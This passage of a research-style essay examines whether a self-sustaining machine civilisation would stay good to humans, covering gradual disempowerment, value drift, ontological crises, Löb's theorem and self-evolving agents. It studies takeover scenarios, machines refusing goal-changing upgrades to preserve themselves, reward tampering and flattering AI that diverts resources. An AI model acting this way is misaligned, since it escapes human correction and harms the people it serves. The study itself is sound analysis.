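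Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, have a better reply. If reasoning can discover moral truths, minds that start with different opinions might converge on the same answers, as mathematicians in different countries do. The machines' original goals would then matter less the longer they reflected.

This would protect people only if the machines acted on what they discovered. A con artist can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it. The discovery would also have to favour people. An impartial morality might imply that the resources supporting one person would do more good supporting a thousand happier machines, in which case a morally perfect society would let humanity dwindle.

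Özkural examines eleven general goals for AI, such as maximising the number of free minds or preserving life and culture, rather than relying on intelligence alone to keep it good to people. He finds that even goals that seem benevolent could be very risky. His simplest remedy is to build AI that only answers questions or does set tasks and never acts on its own, which rules out a society that runs itself.

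### Building benevolence in

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal can accompany high intelligence, including a lasting wish to look after people. If the thesis is right, designers may be able to build benevolence into machines, but there is less reason to expect it to appear by itself.

In the most promising version, the designers would give the machines the aim of finding out what is good for people and providing it, rather than a fixed list of rules. The designers would protect that aim with the stored minds and fresh copies that Finnveden and colleagues propose. The machines would also have their own reason to protect it, because a successor that cared less would treat people worse.

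A goal can be very close to benevolence and still have terrible results. A machine whose goal was for people to report being happy might keep them permanently drugged. The designers would have to notice such an error before handing over power, and the corrected goal would then have to survive the machine's learning and redesign.

### One star in 250 billion

Designers have much less to achieve if providing for people takes only a tiny share of the machines' resources. If the machines filled the galaxy and left people one of its 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, they would give up 4 × 10⁻¹² of what they have. The same share of today's world economy would be about 400 dollars a year.

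The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that people will probably survive in comfort but permanently lose control of nearly everything. It compares their prospects with those of animals. People drive species to extinction when preserving them takes a lot of resources, and farm animals suffer because farmers profit from them. The essay argues that a superintelligent society would have no use for people, so it would gain nothing by exploiting them. With a large enough advantage, it would also have nothing to fear from them. Its technology would already be excellent, so preserving people would use up little of value except matter and computing.

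However, if the machines place no value at all on people, even 4 × 10⁻¹² of the galaxy is too much to leave to them, because the machines could use that star for something they do value. The essay accepts this and expresses the hope that training on human writing will leave AI with at least a slight concern for people. It suggests that most of us wouldn't want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it was safe and took almost no resources.

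One reader called this a very fragile equilibrium, because machines that cared slightly less would let people die out and machines that cared slightly more would share power.

Another reader repeated an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so machines that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave the planet its daylight and lose very little energy. The same fraction of ten billion dollars is about 4.50 dollars, yet a stranger can't expect to get that from a billionaire by asking. The essay's author replied that billionaires face far more requests than they could meet, whereas humanity as a whole is easy to notice and would take few resources to preserve. Other readers pointed out that people do spend money on endangered species. But those who receive charity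 seldom choose what they get. Jeff Bezos, for example, paid to raise Apollo 11's engines from the seabed and gave them to a museum. The public may enjoy them but never asked for them.

The figure of 4 × 10⁻¹² also assumes that the machines have already filled the galaxy. At the start they would have only the Sun, which people need, and all their factories would be on or near the Earth. A society in a hurry might put its immediate goals ahead of a slight concern for people. The essay's author conceded that scanning everyone and recreating them later might take the fewest resources. A society willing to use even less could skip the scans and restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, but everyone now alive would die.

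If all the machines shared the loss of setting aside one star for people, competition would hardly affect their willingness to do it. A lineage that lost 4 × 10⁻¹² of its growth in each round of copying would fall behind by less than one part in ten million over 20,000 rounds. But among rival lineages, the one that held the Solar System would bear the whole loss, which would be a thousandth of its resources if it had only a thousand stars. It might also have to defend people against neighbours that did not care about them.

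Machine colonies thousands of light years away would never meet a person, so their concern for people could fade without any visible effect until their ships came back. The essay's prediction that a slight concern would last indefinitely therefore holds only if the machines can prevent unwanted changes of values in all their descendants, however distant.

### When nobody needs people

Designers could align every machine and people could still lose their influence, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument makes six claims:

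1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As machines take over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may be better than people at earning the rewards.
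5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying against laws that would protect them.
6. If the systems all drift away from human interests together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on how far these systems serve people because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Someone with a wage can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages too. If machines did all the work, people would lose their main source of money, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want.

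Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight and staff offices, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse an order. States that live on oil income depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

Culture has had a similar limit, because a community ruined by a harmful ideology could no longer spread it. If machines can write, share and preserve ideas themselves, an ideology could flourish while destroying the people who hold it.

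Obvious remedies can make the problem worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute kind, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford food even as the economy booms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to regain their influence. Elections could continue long after that point without affecting any important decision.

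A self-sustaining machine civilisation is the extreme case, because by definition it does not need people for any task. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, its ordinary incentives would not protect people. How it treated them would depend entirely on the machines' values and whatever rules still bound the machines.

### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, argues that people would lose their wages but keep their property. They would still own companies, land and data centres, and AI could invest the income for them. If machines also earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax anything above that. A few owners would probably become extremely powerful, while most people would lose influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that a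 catastrophe caused by extreme concentration of power or misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than all people losing power even though alignment had been solved.

Owning most of the old economy may not secure a share of the new one. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

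People's ownership of capital would also have to last as long as the civilisation. Suppose people start with 99% of all capital and machine-owned firms start with 1%. Both earn 20% a year, but the firms reinvest everything while people spend a tenth of their earnings, so people's capital grows by only 18%. After about 270 years people own half of all capital, and after about 550 years they own only 1%, though that 1% is worth far more than everything they started with. A ban on machines owning property would prevent this only while someone could enforce it.

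Other critics think people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario for assuming that every feedback loop makes matters worse while people look on passively. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers have already fought for rules on AI. Jedlička expects serious conflict even before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they think is coming. He also expects the results to differ between Europe, China and the United States.

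This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people would win. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work only while employers need workers, so resistance would have to change things early. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly argues that governments should pass its proposed tax on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Its comparison with oil states is overdone, since it claims that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of those two. Those countries are better evidence that people can live comfortably with little political power.

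*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AI systems would run for human owners. In response to the worry that AI would disempower people, it argues that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that the remedies for many kinds of disempowerment are political. But these remedies need voters who still have power and want to use it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture will go wrong first, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. If AI had already changed what voters wanted, they might not vote for the remedies.

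The process could also begin before machines work without people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. An office worker with an assistant might outperform one without, even if the assistant's suggestions gradually moved the work away from what people value.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to supply the kind of concrete scenario that a reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted, and finds it more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them hard truths. To keep up, people have to use systems that give them a little value and divert more than 99% of the resources to the machines' own purposes. Countries can't agree to stop, because none will let another's AI inspect its systems closely enough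 to verify a promise. The piece still considers cultural change on this scale unlikely, partly because radical cultural change often comes as an older generation dies off, which would not happen in this scenario.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers solve alignment, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

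### Comfort without authority

If people survived under machine rule, their lives could vary greatly. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises 12 possible futures that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0*. In three of them, a superintelligence holds power over people and keeps at least some of them alive.

| Scenario | What people have | What they cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
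| Benevolent dictator | Freedom from disease, poverty and crime, and a choice of regions with different laws | Whether the AI rules, whether it watches them, and where humanity as a whole is going |
| Protector god | Happiness and a feeling of control over their own destiny | What the AI secretly arranges, since many people doubt that it exists |
| Zookeeper | Survival, for the few the AI keeps | Almost anything; they feel like zoo animals |

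Most people under the benevolent dictator approve of it. They can spend a week studying the laws of physics the AI has discovered and then go to the beach. Some still resent the surveillance or want more children than the rules allow, and others find their lives hollow. The protector god avoids some of this resentment by hiding its existence, but this also prevents people from objecting to its rule.

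Some writers think a well-run version of this would be excellent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand over to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It compares human control to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, suggested that peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. Like Duvenaud, he cites the aristocracy, but points out that few people regret its loss of influence.

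Barnett's comparison assumes that the new holders of power have lives that matter. That was plainly true when aristocrats lost influence to other people. If machines turn out to have no experiences, their rise would benefit nobody.

Kulveit and colleagues regard humanity's loss of authority as enormous even if nobody's living standards fall, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards ends of their own choosing. In their bleaker scenarios, they compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also objects that, with only a tiny share of the universe's resources, no person could ever become the equal of the ruling minds. Its author would rather delay advanced AI, for a thousand years if necessary, than accept such a share within ten.

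Keeping some authority also protects people from bad decisions made on their behalf. A patient lets a surgeon make decisions without feeling any loss, partly because the patient can refuse the operation, find another surgeon or sue. People under the benevolent dictator have no such options, and they would need some remaining power to change or stop it if its goals shifted until it resembled the zookeeper.

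### Who the creators are

A promise to be good to "the creators" is ambiguous because the creators could be the engineers who built the first systems, the company that employed them, the state that licensed the company, or everyone whose writing went into the training data. These groups want different things, and Özkural thinks human preferences contradict one another so badly that it is hard to see who would be fit to train an AI on everyone's behalf.

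Developers and governments are already making some of these choices. Jedlička describes "foundational imprints", early decisions that have lasting effects on later models. AI companies write their own policies into their systems, some Chinese models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions, and Elon Musk has promoted his company's chatbot as "anti-woke". If a machine civilisation descended from such systems, a marketing decision from the 2020s could still influence it thousands of years later. Tegmark argued in February 2026 that people's safety and basic rights should depend on law rather than a company's internal policy. Lawmakers would then make the choice instead of companies, but they answer to the current voters of one country.

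Later generations have no say in the values built into AI now. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns against fixing one decade's moral views in AI, and Bostrom thinks a machine's ethics should improve on ours, as ours have improved on those of societies that kept slaves. The computer scientist Ernest Davis has said he would feel safer with a superintelligence that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that reconsidered morality for itself. Davis's choice keeps the machine predictable, but it would also preserve the wrongs a period accepted, such as slavery in 1700.

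Tegmark's benevolent dictator handles some disagreements by giving each region its own laws. A religious community can live by its rules while its neighbours ignore them. Regional laws do not work for decisions that everyone has to share. If some people want the other stars left untouched and others want them settled by humans, separate regions on Earth cannot satisfy both.

Counting humanity as a single creator hides these conflicts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that its measure of human influence leaves open how people share that influence, so a world in which ten people commanded all the machines might score well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses "the future of humanity" for all the minds that develop from our civilisation, which might eventually include no biological humans. A machine society could keep its promise to humanity in that sense even if all biological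 humans died.

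## Whether goals can survive learning and redesign

A promise to look after "the creators" lasts only as long as the machines' goals do, however the designers define the term. There is a well-known argument that machines would want to keep their goals, but it doesn't show that they could.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described tendencies that he expected in advanced AI systems of any design unless their designers counteracted them. One is to protect their goals from change, because an agent can judge a proposed change only by its current goals. Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep a city's water clean, and engineers offer an upgrade that would double its speed but make saving money its only goal instead. The upgraded machine would let the water get dirty whenever cleaning it was expensive, so the current machine has a reason to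 refuse, even though it would not regret the upgrade afterwards. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* treats goal protection as part of self-preservation, since a system with different goals would probably stop working towards its present ones.

The argument applies only to agents that care about the future. A machine that wants only to finish today's repairs has no reason to care what it will want tomorrow. An agent might also accept a small change in its goals in return for enough resources to serve its other goals much better. Machines also have the same reason to protect bad goals as good ones.

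Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and turn them into a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers and must decide how much each game matters relative to the other. Machines that had to give people both safety and freedom would face the same problem, because their founders may never have decided how much freedom to give up for more safety. Once a machine settled on a trade-off, it would have a reason to protect it, even though no founder had chosen it.

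An agent can want to keep a goal and still lose it. Someone who takes a well-paid job for a few years to fund something they care about may intend to leave, then stay because their wishes have changed. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, asked whether systems would still behave as their makers intended after many generations of self-improvement. He argued that such systems would converge on one architecture, derived from von Neumann's work on economics. This would make the form of their minds more predictable, but not their goals, because a utility function can rank a world of thriving people highest or lowest.

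### Goals mixed in with everything else

If a machine kept its goals in a separate file, it could learn new facts and improve every other part of itself while error correction kept the file intact. But its goals may be mixed in with the rest of its mind, a possibility that the safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* are meant to address.

Suppose a machine that looks after hospital patients has learned a number between 0 and 1 for how much a complaint of pain matters. It uses the number both to predict whether a patient will get worse and to decide how much time to give the patient. Over a year, it sees that most patients who complain of pain recover without help, so it lowers the number from 0.8 to 0.3. Its predictions improve, but it also gives less time to patients in pain, even though it has learned nothing about whether pain matters. Copying the number perfectly from then on, even for a billion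 years, would preserve this change.

Designers who knew that the number did both jobs could split it in two, but finding every such overlap would be far harder in a mind with billions of learned numbers. Von Neumann's self-copying machine avoided this difficulty because it could copy its tape, a structural description of the machine, without any record of what the symbols were for. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a self-improving AI needs a complete functional description of itself, which covers what its parts do as well as how they fit together.

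*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a reason to expect gaps in any such description. Traditional theories treat an agent as standing outside its environment with a model of every detail, but a real agent is part of the world it models, and its model has to fit inside that world too. A model that takes up only part of a mind will usually leave out some details of that mind, and a change in goals could begin in those details.

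Even storing the goals in a separate file would not fully protect them. If a goal in the file is "keep people healthy", the machine still has to use the rest of its mind to work out what people and health are.

### When better science removes the concept

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal no longer has a clear meaning. The paper's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

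He worked through a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc's program looks for a map that matches each state in the new model to one or more states in the old. The new state then gets the value of the old states it matches, weighted by probability:

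U_new(s) = Σ φ(r given s) × U_old(r)

Here s is a state in the new model, r runs over the states in the old one, and φ is the probability that the map assigns to each match. The program also builds a map from the old model to the new one, and chooses both maps so that either model can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a step there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by using the new model directly.

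The best map from ten attempts gave the matches below. The last column shows the results of applying the same map to a different goal placed in the second of the original four locations.

| New location | Matching old location | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was old location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
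| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives unchanged because the agent can see when it is at an end of the corridor, but the goal about the middle acquires a half-value that nobody chose. Goals about things the agent can observe should generally be easier to translate than goals about distinctions it can't.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, becomes too slow for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions never change, which would be false for machines that redesigned their own bodies. The search also found several solutions that it could not improve by small steps, so two machines might translate the same goal differently. Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal as a signal that the machine receives, such as a reward, but de Blanc rejects this because the signal only stands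 in for what people want and the machine might tamper with it.

There is some reason for optimism about larger cases, because a better theory has to agree with the old one wherever the old one predicted correctly. Thermostats, for example, kept working after physicists adopted quantum theory. But some concepts have no counterpart in the new theory. If founders told their machines to save souls and the machines later concluded that there were no souls, no mapping from the old theory to the new one would supply a replacement.

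The concept of a person works well for everyone alive today, but it could also cause trouble if later technology produces merged minds, copies that sleep for centuries, or simulations that exist only for one conversation. A machine that looked for the nearest match might count a convincing imitation as a person and protect it at a real person's expense. The stored minds in *AGI and Lock-in* could rule on such cases, but they start with the founders' concepts. Someone would first have to teach them the new science, and learning it might put them through the same crisis.

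### Why a machine cannot simply vouch for its successor

Testing can find faults in a new design, but it can't show that there are none. A mathematical proof could, if its assumptions were true. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar ones in turn, a repeating pattern they called "tiling". A theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955 obstructs the most straightforward way of building such agents.

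Löb's theorem concerns any formal system T that can do basic arithmetic and describe its own proofs. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. In symbols, with □P meaning "T proves P":

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

According to the theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. If T could prove this for every P, it would also prove false statements such as 0 = 1.

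The proof uses a self-referential sentence S: "If T proves S, then P is true." Suppose T can prove that if T proves P, then P is true.

1. If T proves S, it also proves "if T proves S, then P is true", because S is equivalent to that.
2. If T proves S, it can also prove that it has done so, by checking the proof.
3. Combining these, if T proves S, then T proves P.
4. T can carry out this reasoning itself. Since it can also prove that P is true if it proves P, it can prove "if T proves S, then P is true".
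5. That is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S. It can check this proof too, and from step 4 it follows that T proves P.

Suppose machine A acts only when it can prove in T that an action is safe. It plans to build machine B, which is smarter but follows the same rule in the same system.

1. A cannot list everything B will do, because predicting a cleverer machine's every choice would mean doing B's thinking in advance.
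2. A knows that B will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
3. To conclude that all B's actions will be safe, A has to prove, for each possible action, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. A works in T as well. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about an action only if T already proves that the action is safe.
5. A could therefore approve B in this way only if T proved every possible action safe, including the disastrous ones.

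A has to reject B, although B has the same goals and the same standards of proof. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

One way round it is to give A a stronger system, made up of T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. A can then approve a successor that uses plain T, but that successor can't approve another machine like itself. Founders could add more layers, each with an axiom that whatever the layer below proves is true. A million layers would allow a million redesigns. However, each machine would have a weaker system than its parent, and the founders would have to set the number of redesigns in advance.

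A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggested that each machine could require its successor to follow the same proof rule and pass it on. The reader recognised that this would stop the machines from improving their basic logic. This requirement also gives a machine no proof that actions satisfying the rule are safe.

### Trust without complete proof

The obstacle remains for real machines, which have time only for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) sets out a version of Löb's theorem for machines that search only for proofs up to a length k. Suppose the system can prove, for every k above some threshold, that a statement is true if it has a proof within that length. Then, for large enough k, the statement does have such a proof.

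The same theorem can help machines cooperate. Suppose two identical programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Löb's theorem guarantees that they will find such a proof, and so cooperate, if they can search far enough. Copies in a machine society might therefore make reliable agreements with each other but still be unable to certify a redesigned successor.

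Changing the logic is another option. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, and offers two logics that let an agent reason about its own beliefs without contradiction. But a consistent agent may still have no good evidence that its successor is safe.

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). A machine that reasons with probabilities could therefore be almost sure of its successor without proving that every conclusion the successor reached would be true.

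It would also need probabilities for mathematical statements that it had not yet had time to check. Logical induction, a method Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, supplies them. For example, a machine that has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi might give each possible digit a 10% chance. A common test of rational belief is whether a bookmaker could offer a set of bets that someone would accept and be certain to lose money on. Any real machine would fail this test against a bookmaker with unlimited computing power, who would already know the digit. Logical induction requires only that the beliefs be hard to exploit, judged by how complicated a betting strategy would have to be and how much computation it would need.

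Logical induction handles some of the self-reference that causes trouble for proof, but Demski and colleagues describe several gaps. The machine's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. At any moment it has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement describing its entire state of belief would be too large to be among them. Demski and a co-author tried to add what a suitable decision method would need, but the resulting method was not very good and they did not get a tiling theorem from it.

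An agent may want to rewrite itself even when it doesn't want to change its goals. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for ten dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent a hundred dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay on heads expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10, or 45 dollars. After heads, paying only loses ten dollars, so an agent that looks only at its present situation will refuse. Before the flip, such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it pays on heads.

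Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. The agent chooses whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The theorem's assumptions are severe. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and it can't lead to further modifications. The agent has to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. The theorem also covers only the effects of what an agent does, leaving out any effects of how it thinks or what hardware it uses. It therefore fits an agent with nothing to gain from better hardware, whereas a self-improving society would ordinarily upgrade to think faster or use less energy.

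Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches. They expect some restrictions to remain in any realistic version, because an agent that learns from experience will never have seen all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. A theorem about which changes an agent prefers doesn't cover changes it fails to notice, such as the hospital machine's falling concern for pain.

Few people seem to be working on the problem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a post from November 2024, Demski invited people to work with him on tiling for ten hours a week and said he had no funding for the project. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* replaces the goal of exact certification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be enough for a single redesign, but the remaining risk adds up over many redesigns.

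### A million redesigns

If each redesign preserves the goals with probability 1 − ε, the chance that they survive n redesigns is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of surviving a million redesigns, ε can be at most about one in a hundred million.

| Risk in each redesign | Chance of surviving 1,000 redesigns | Chance of surviving a million | Chance of surviving a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
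| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% | about 1 in 22,000 |

As with yearly risks, the goals can last for ever only if the risks from all the redesigns add up to a finite total. If the first redesign carries a 1% risk of losing the goals and the risk halves each time, the total stays under 2% however many redesigns follow, and the goals have about a 98% chance of lasting for ever.

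A slower decline in risk can still preserve the goals for a very long time. Suppose the risk in the nth redesign is 1% divided by n. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so the goals are certain to fail eventually. But they have an 87% chance of surviving a million redesigns, and that chance doesn't fall to 50% until about 7 × 10²⁹ redesigns. For practical purposes, this might be as good as lasting for ever.

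Showing that the risk really falls would be hard. To be 95% sure from tests alone that a failure rate is below ε, engineers need about 3/ε tests without a failure. For a risk of one in a hundred million, that is 300 million tests, all realistic enough to reveal a change in goals. If the risk is supposed to halve with each redesign, the number of tests has to double each time, reaching about 330 quintillion by the 41st redesign. Testing would soon become impractical, so the machines would need a much better understanding of their own minds, or proofs of the kind that Löb's theorem makes difficult.

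Smarter machines may be better at such work, but they would also have to check smarter successors, whose workings might be harder to understand. Improvement alone therefore doesn't guarantee that ε will fall.

Goals may also change a little at a time. Suppose each redesign shifts them by a thousandth of the distance at which the founders would no longer recognise them. If the shifts all go the same way, the goals become unrecognisable after 1,000 redesigns. If each shift is in a random direction, most of them cancel out, and the same change typically takes about a million redesigns. Competition makes the first case more likely, because it keeps favouring shifts that speed up copying. An agent's wish to protect its goals would do little to stop this drift, since each generation would protect the slightly altered goals it inherited.

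### Constancy and progress

The resets and tests proposed in *AGI and Lock-in* would reduce ε, and slower redesign would reduce n. Comparing each new design with the original, instead of only with its parent, could also stop small shifts from adding up. These are good reasons to expect much less drift than in an unsupervised line of machines.

But these safeguards limit the society's ability to advance. A reset erases what a machine has learned unless another machine keeps the knowledge, and that machine can drift. Comparison with the original requires judges who share the founders' outlook but can follow science perhaps a million years ahead of the founders' own. Slow redesign limits progress more obviously. If each redesign carried a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of changing the society's goals, a society that redesigned its minds once every thousand years would have a 99% chance of keeping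 its goals for a billion years. If it redesigned its minds daily, it would have the same chance of keeping its goals for less than 3,000 years, but rivals might overtake a society that chose the slower pace.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that when the right decision remains unclear, a cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from whatever causes the confusion and accept an imperfect but safe answer. Taken to the extreme, this leads to the stagnant society described earlier, with no new philosophy or technology. The paper also concedes that free moral inquiry might lead all institutions to behave in much the same way. If it did, only institutions that refused some of that inquiry could preserve a wide variety of founding values.

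A society with kind goals can still be cruel if it refuses to learn. Many surgeons once believed that newborn babies could not feel pain as adults do, and operated on them with little or no anaesthetic. A machine society that had stopped learning about people then could have continued this practice indefinitely while sincerely trying to help. To stop, it would have needed to change its beliefs about babies without losing its concern for them. A mind that mixes beliefs and values may not be able to change its beliefs without risking its values.

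The best compromise may be to keep redesigning only until technological maturity. If machines reached it after 10,000 redesigns, each with a one-in-a-million risk of losing their goals, the goals would have a 99% chance of surviving. The machines could then keep their design fixed and continue to learn about the people in their care, with frequent checks against the original. New arguments and new kinds of people could still cause some drift. A society that never stopped redesigning its minds would have to keep lowering the risk from each redesign, and nobody yet has a method of testing or proof that could ensure this.

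## What today's AI agents do when left to run themselves

Researchers can leave groups of AI agents alone for a few days, or a few rounds of training, and measure what changes, though they can't run a machine society for a million years to see what happens to its goals. An agent is a program that uses a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to plan and to act through tools. In February 2026 a group of AI researchers claimed that a society of such agents must become less safe if it keeps training itself without outside help. They called this the self-evolution trilemma and supported it with a mathematical argument and experiments.

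### The trilemma

The trilemma is the claim that no society can combine all three of continuous self-evolution (the agents keep learning from their own output), complete isolation (no people or outside data correct them) and unchanging safety.

To define safety, the group represents human values as a reference distribution, π*. This gives the probability of everything the agents might say or do if they behaved as people would want. P_t is the agents' actual distribution after t rounds of training. The gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

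D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) × ln[π*(z) / P_t(z)]

Here z runs over the possible behaviours. The divergence is zero if the distributions match, and it grows when the agents seldom do something the reference calls for. For example, suppose agents answer medical questions, and in the reference 1% of answers tell the person to call an ambulance. If the agents give that advice only 0.01% of the time, the divergence is about 0.036. If they never give it, the divergence is infinite.

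In each round, the agents produce N samples of behaviour and then train on them. A behaviour with probability P is missing from all N samples with probability (1 − P)^N. If P is one in 10,000 and N is 5,000, the behaviour has a 61% chance of being missing, which leaves the agents with no training on it that round. The researchers assume that when neither the behaviour nor anything similar appears in the samples, its probability shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. The behaviour is then more likely to be missing from the next round too. The lost probability may go to unsafe behaviour, or to a few safe habits that crowd out the rest. In an extreme case of the second, an agent would refuse every medical question.

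The group also relies on a general result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If each generation of agents learns only from the one before, then

I(V; M_{t+1}) ≤ I(V; M_t)

where V is human values, M_t is the agents after t rounds, and I measures how much information one contains about the other. A photocopy of a photocopy obeys the same rule, since it can't restore detail that the first copy lost.

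### A copy that never trains

The inequality rules out a gain in information but does not require a loss. A computer can copy a file a thousand times without losing anything and still satisfy it. The loss in the trilemma comes from the training rule, under which each generation learns only from a limited sample of the previous generation's behaviour.

A society could avoid this loss by keeping its original agents, M₀, in error-corrected storage and never training them further. Its complete state would then consist of M₀ and the current agents, M_t, so it would always contain as much information about human values as it did at the start, however far M_t drifted. The society would still be isolated, because it would receive nothing from outside.

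The group itself suggests something close to this, which is to compare the agents with the original model every so many rounds and return to an earlier version if they have diverged too far. This would keep the society isolated, unlike other remedies such as human reviewers or regular supplies of real-world data. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than the trilemma, that a society will tend to lose its founders' values if it learns only from its own latest output.

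Research on model collapse, the deterioration of models that learn from the output of earlier models, leads to a similar conclusion. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the real data follow a bell curve in many dimensions and every generation replaces all its training data with the last generation's output. After T generations, the expected distance from the real distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

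1 − exp[−T²d / (128πn)]

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest number of samples. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 samples, this minimum is about 1% after 20 generations and 63% after 200. Keeping even 1% of real data changes the picture. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise concludes that models avoid collapse if each generation adds its output to the original data instead of replacing them. A machine society could keep those original data in a sealed archive.

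An archive, like any stored record of the founders' values, helps only if the society acts on it. The founders would therefore have to give the archived agents authority, such as the power to block an update, and later generations would have to respect that authority.

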